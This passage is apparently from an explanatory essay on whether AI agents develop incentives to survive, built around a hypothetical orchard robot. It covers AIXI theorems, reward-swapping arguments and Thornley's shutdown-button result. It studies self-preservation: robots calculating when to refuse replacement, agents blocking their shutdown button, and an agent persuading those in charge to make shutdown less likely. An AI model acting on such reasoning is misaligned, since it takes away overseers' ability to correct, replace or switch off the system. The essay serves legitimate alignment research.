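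Tarsney admits that the supposition is an idealisation, and it can fail in important cases. If the owners will start the spare robot only when the first is destroyed, the first robot can't get the same result by standing idle. Gallow also lets Sia care about whether she is alive, so "dead" and "alive but idle" are different outcomes for her. Tarsney adds that real options rarely include everything their alternatives offer, and that when they don't, his result may not predict what an agent will do.

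In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow defended his account of rational choice as standard and described two opposing influences on whether an agent chooses a power-seeking plan. Such plans are more numerous, which makes the agent more likely to choose one, but they are also less predictable, which counts against choosing them. He said he had no idea which influence would be stronger in a particular decision.

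### Goals that need the agent

Random desires are a poor starting assumption for an agent that people build. Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it, but he sets this aside because he is testing Bostrom's argument. Owners buy an orchard robot because it helps the orchard. If training even roughly succeeds in giving the robot the same goal, staying in operation will probably serve that goal, at least until a better robot is available.

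Clark uses this point against Gallow. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some time, stopping the agent early makes the goal harder to achieve, and we don't need to know how common such goals are to see this. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

An agent may also have several conflicting goals. Thorstad points out that survival can help with one goal and still be bad for the whole set. If a robot wants healthy trees and also wants to respect its owners' wishes, it has reasons both to continue and to stop when they ask it to stop. Heylighen objects more generally that arguments for convergence are about an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents have no single utility function. These objections weaken any claim that all intelligent agents must seek survival, but an agent with many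 goals could still notice that most of them would be set back if it were gone.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to derive shutdown avoidance from how training works. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, another can be made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Under the new function, shutdown is no longer best if the agent cares enough about later rewards. Each such state allows a different swap, so when there are many of them, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

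Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that training tells an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. A model that has learned not to steal an ordinary snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise concludes from Gallow's result that these arguments need more substantial assumptions about the agent, possibly including technical ones about how it is built.

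### Why death is worth zero to AIXI

Whether an agent values survival can depend on its rewards, even if its intelligence is unlimited. Martin and colleagues studied a version of AIXI that knows exactly how its environment works, so it doesn't share ordinary AIXI's growing belief that it will survive. They assumed that it always has at least one action whose value isn't zero, and proved that it avoids any action certain to kill it immediately if its rewards are never negative. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

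AIXI evaluates a plan by multiplying each possible future reward by its probability, reducing later rewards if it discounts the future, and adding up the results. After death there are no more rewards to add, so death contributes zero without anyone having to choose that value. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent behaves just as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step. An agent therefore doesn't need an explicit representation of death to avoid it.

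Suppose the agent can either live for ten more steps, with a reward of 0.6 at each, or die now. Ignoring discounting, living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. Tomasik's constant *c* has the same effect when it is negative.

The programmers could prevent the reversal by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward too. Death would then bring −1 at each of the ten steps, or −10 in total, and the agent would again choose to live.

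Two agents with unlimited intelligence and complete knowledge can therefore make opposite choices because their designers set the zero point differently. An agent can work out what will happen if it dies, but whether that is good or bad depends on its goals.

AIXI also differs from the orchard robot in its goal, which is to receive rewards, and it can receive them only while it is alive. Even if its rewards depended on healthy trees, an orchard that flourished after its death would give it no reward. Survival is only a means to reward for AIXI, but a successor can't receive the reward on its behalf. If its rewards were positive, it would therefore resist replacement by a much better gardener, as a robot with a terminal aversion to destruction would.

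These theorems concern agents that nobody can build, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently.

### Ignorance, haste and error

Even a clever agent whose goals depend on its survival may need a built-in value for survival, as the orchard robot example shows.

Suppose the robot has never seen a flood and puts the risk of crossing the ditch at 0.1 per cent instead of 10. Avoiding the ditch then seems worth only 0.07 points, less than the 1-point detour, so the robot crosses, even though it knows how much the orchard needs it. A terminal aversion to destruction would hardly help, because the robot would multiply it by the same mistaken probability and get a total of only 0.12 points. An aversion to fast-moving water would keep it out of the ditch. So ignorance of a risk is a reason to build in a better estimate or an aversion to signs of danger, but not an aversion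 to destruction itself.

Haste and a short planning horizon are easier to deal with. The robot can store a rule for backing away from a collapsing bank and an accurate estimate of how the orchard will do beyond the robot's planning horizon, and use both for the sake of the trees. The conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from an added reward doesn't cover a robot with these limits, but the robot still may not need the added reward.

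The robot can also be wrong about its replacement. Suppose the owners offer to scrap it and use the spare, which it believes would raise the orchard's score from 90 to 95. If the spare turns out to be faulty, the score will fall to 20. Let *e* be the probability that the robot is wrong. It should refuse if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, or

70*e* > 5(1 − *e*),

which is true when *e* is above about 6.7 per cent. A robot that knew how often it made such mistakes could work this out without a built-in aversion. But if it thinks it is wrong 1 per cent of the time and is really wrong 20 per cent of the time, it will accept, and the orchard will lose 10 points on average.

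A dislike of destruction worth 50 points would make this robot refuse to be replaced, which would be better for the trees, but it would also make the robot refuse when the spare was certain to be better. Whether the dislike helps overall depends on how often the robot misjudges its replacements without knowing it. Even a very capable planner could make this mistake if it had little experience of being replaced.

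### What the agent needs and what its designers want

A robot's owners may not want it to have an aversion that helps it survive. Thorstad quotes three requirements that the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets for an artificial agent. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause shutdown, because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

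Thornley proved that the second requirement is hard to meet. He considered an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button, it will block the button if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and press the button if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. In the orchard calculation, the robot will block the button or press it unless *G*₁ and *G*₀ are exactly equal.

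Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is also information. Suppose the robot cares about both the trees and the people who eat the fruit. It expects a score of 90 if it carries on and 20 if it stops. Then its owners urgently ask it to stop, and it concludes that there is a 20 per cent chance it is poisoning the fruit, which it would score at −300. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, so it prefers to stop. This works only if the robot cares about the harm and thinks its owners may know something it doesn't. Clark argues that an agent with no such doubts would have reason to make shutdown less likely, even if its goal were human welfare. It might do this without hurting anyone, by persuading the few people in charge.

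LeCun thinks designers can avoid such trouble by adding safeguards to the objective, and compares leaving them out to building cars without brakes. In the 2019 debate, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when problems appeared. Russell took this as evidence that companies do give powerful systems the wrong objective, even if they later change it.

Another approach is to stop the agent from comparing long and short lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, while showing no preference for longer or shorter runs. The agents learned to do both nearly as well as possible. Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If a short run yielded one coin and a longer run yielded ten, an agent that chose between them at random would collect 5.5 on average, while an ordinary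 agent would extend its run and collect ten.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be hard.

The orchard's owners would presumably like a robot that stays out of ditches but stops when they tell it to. An aversion to fast-moving water could help keep it out of ditches without making it averse to being switched off. But a robot that could work out the value of survival might still find a reason to avoid being switched off, because it has to keep running to keep the trees healthy.
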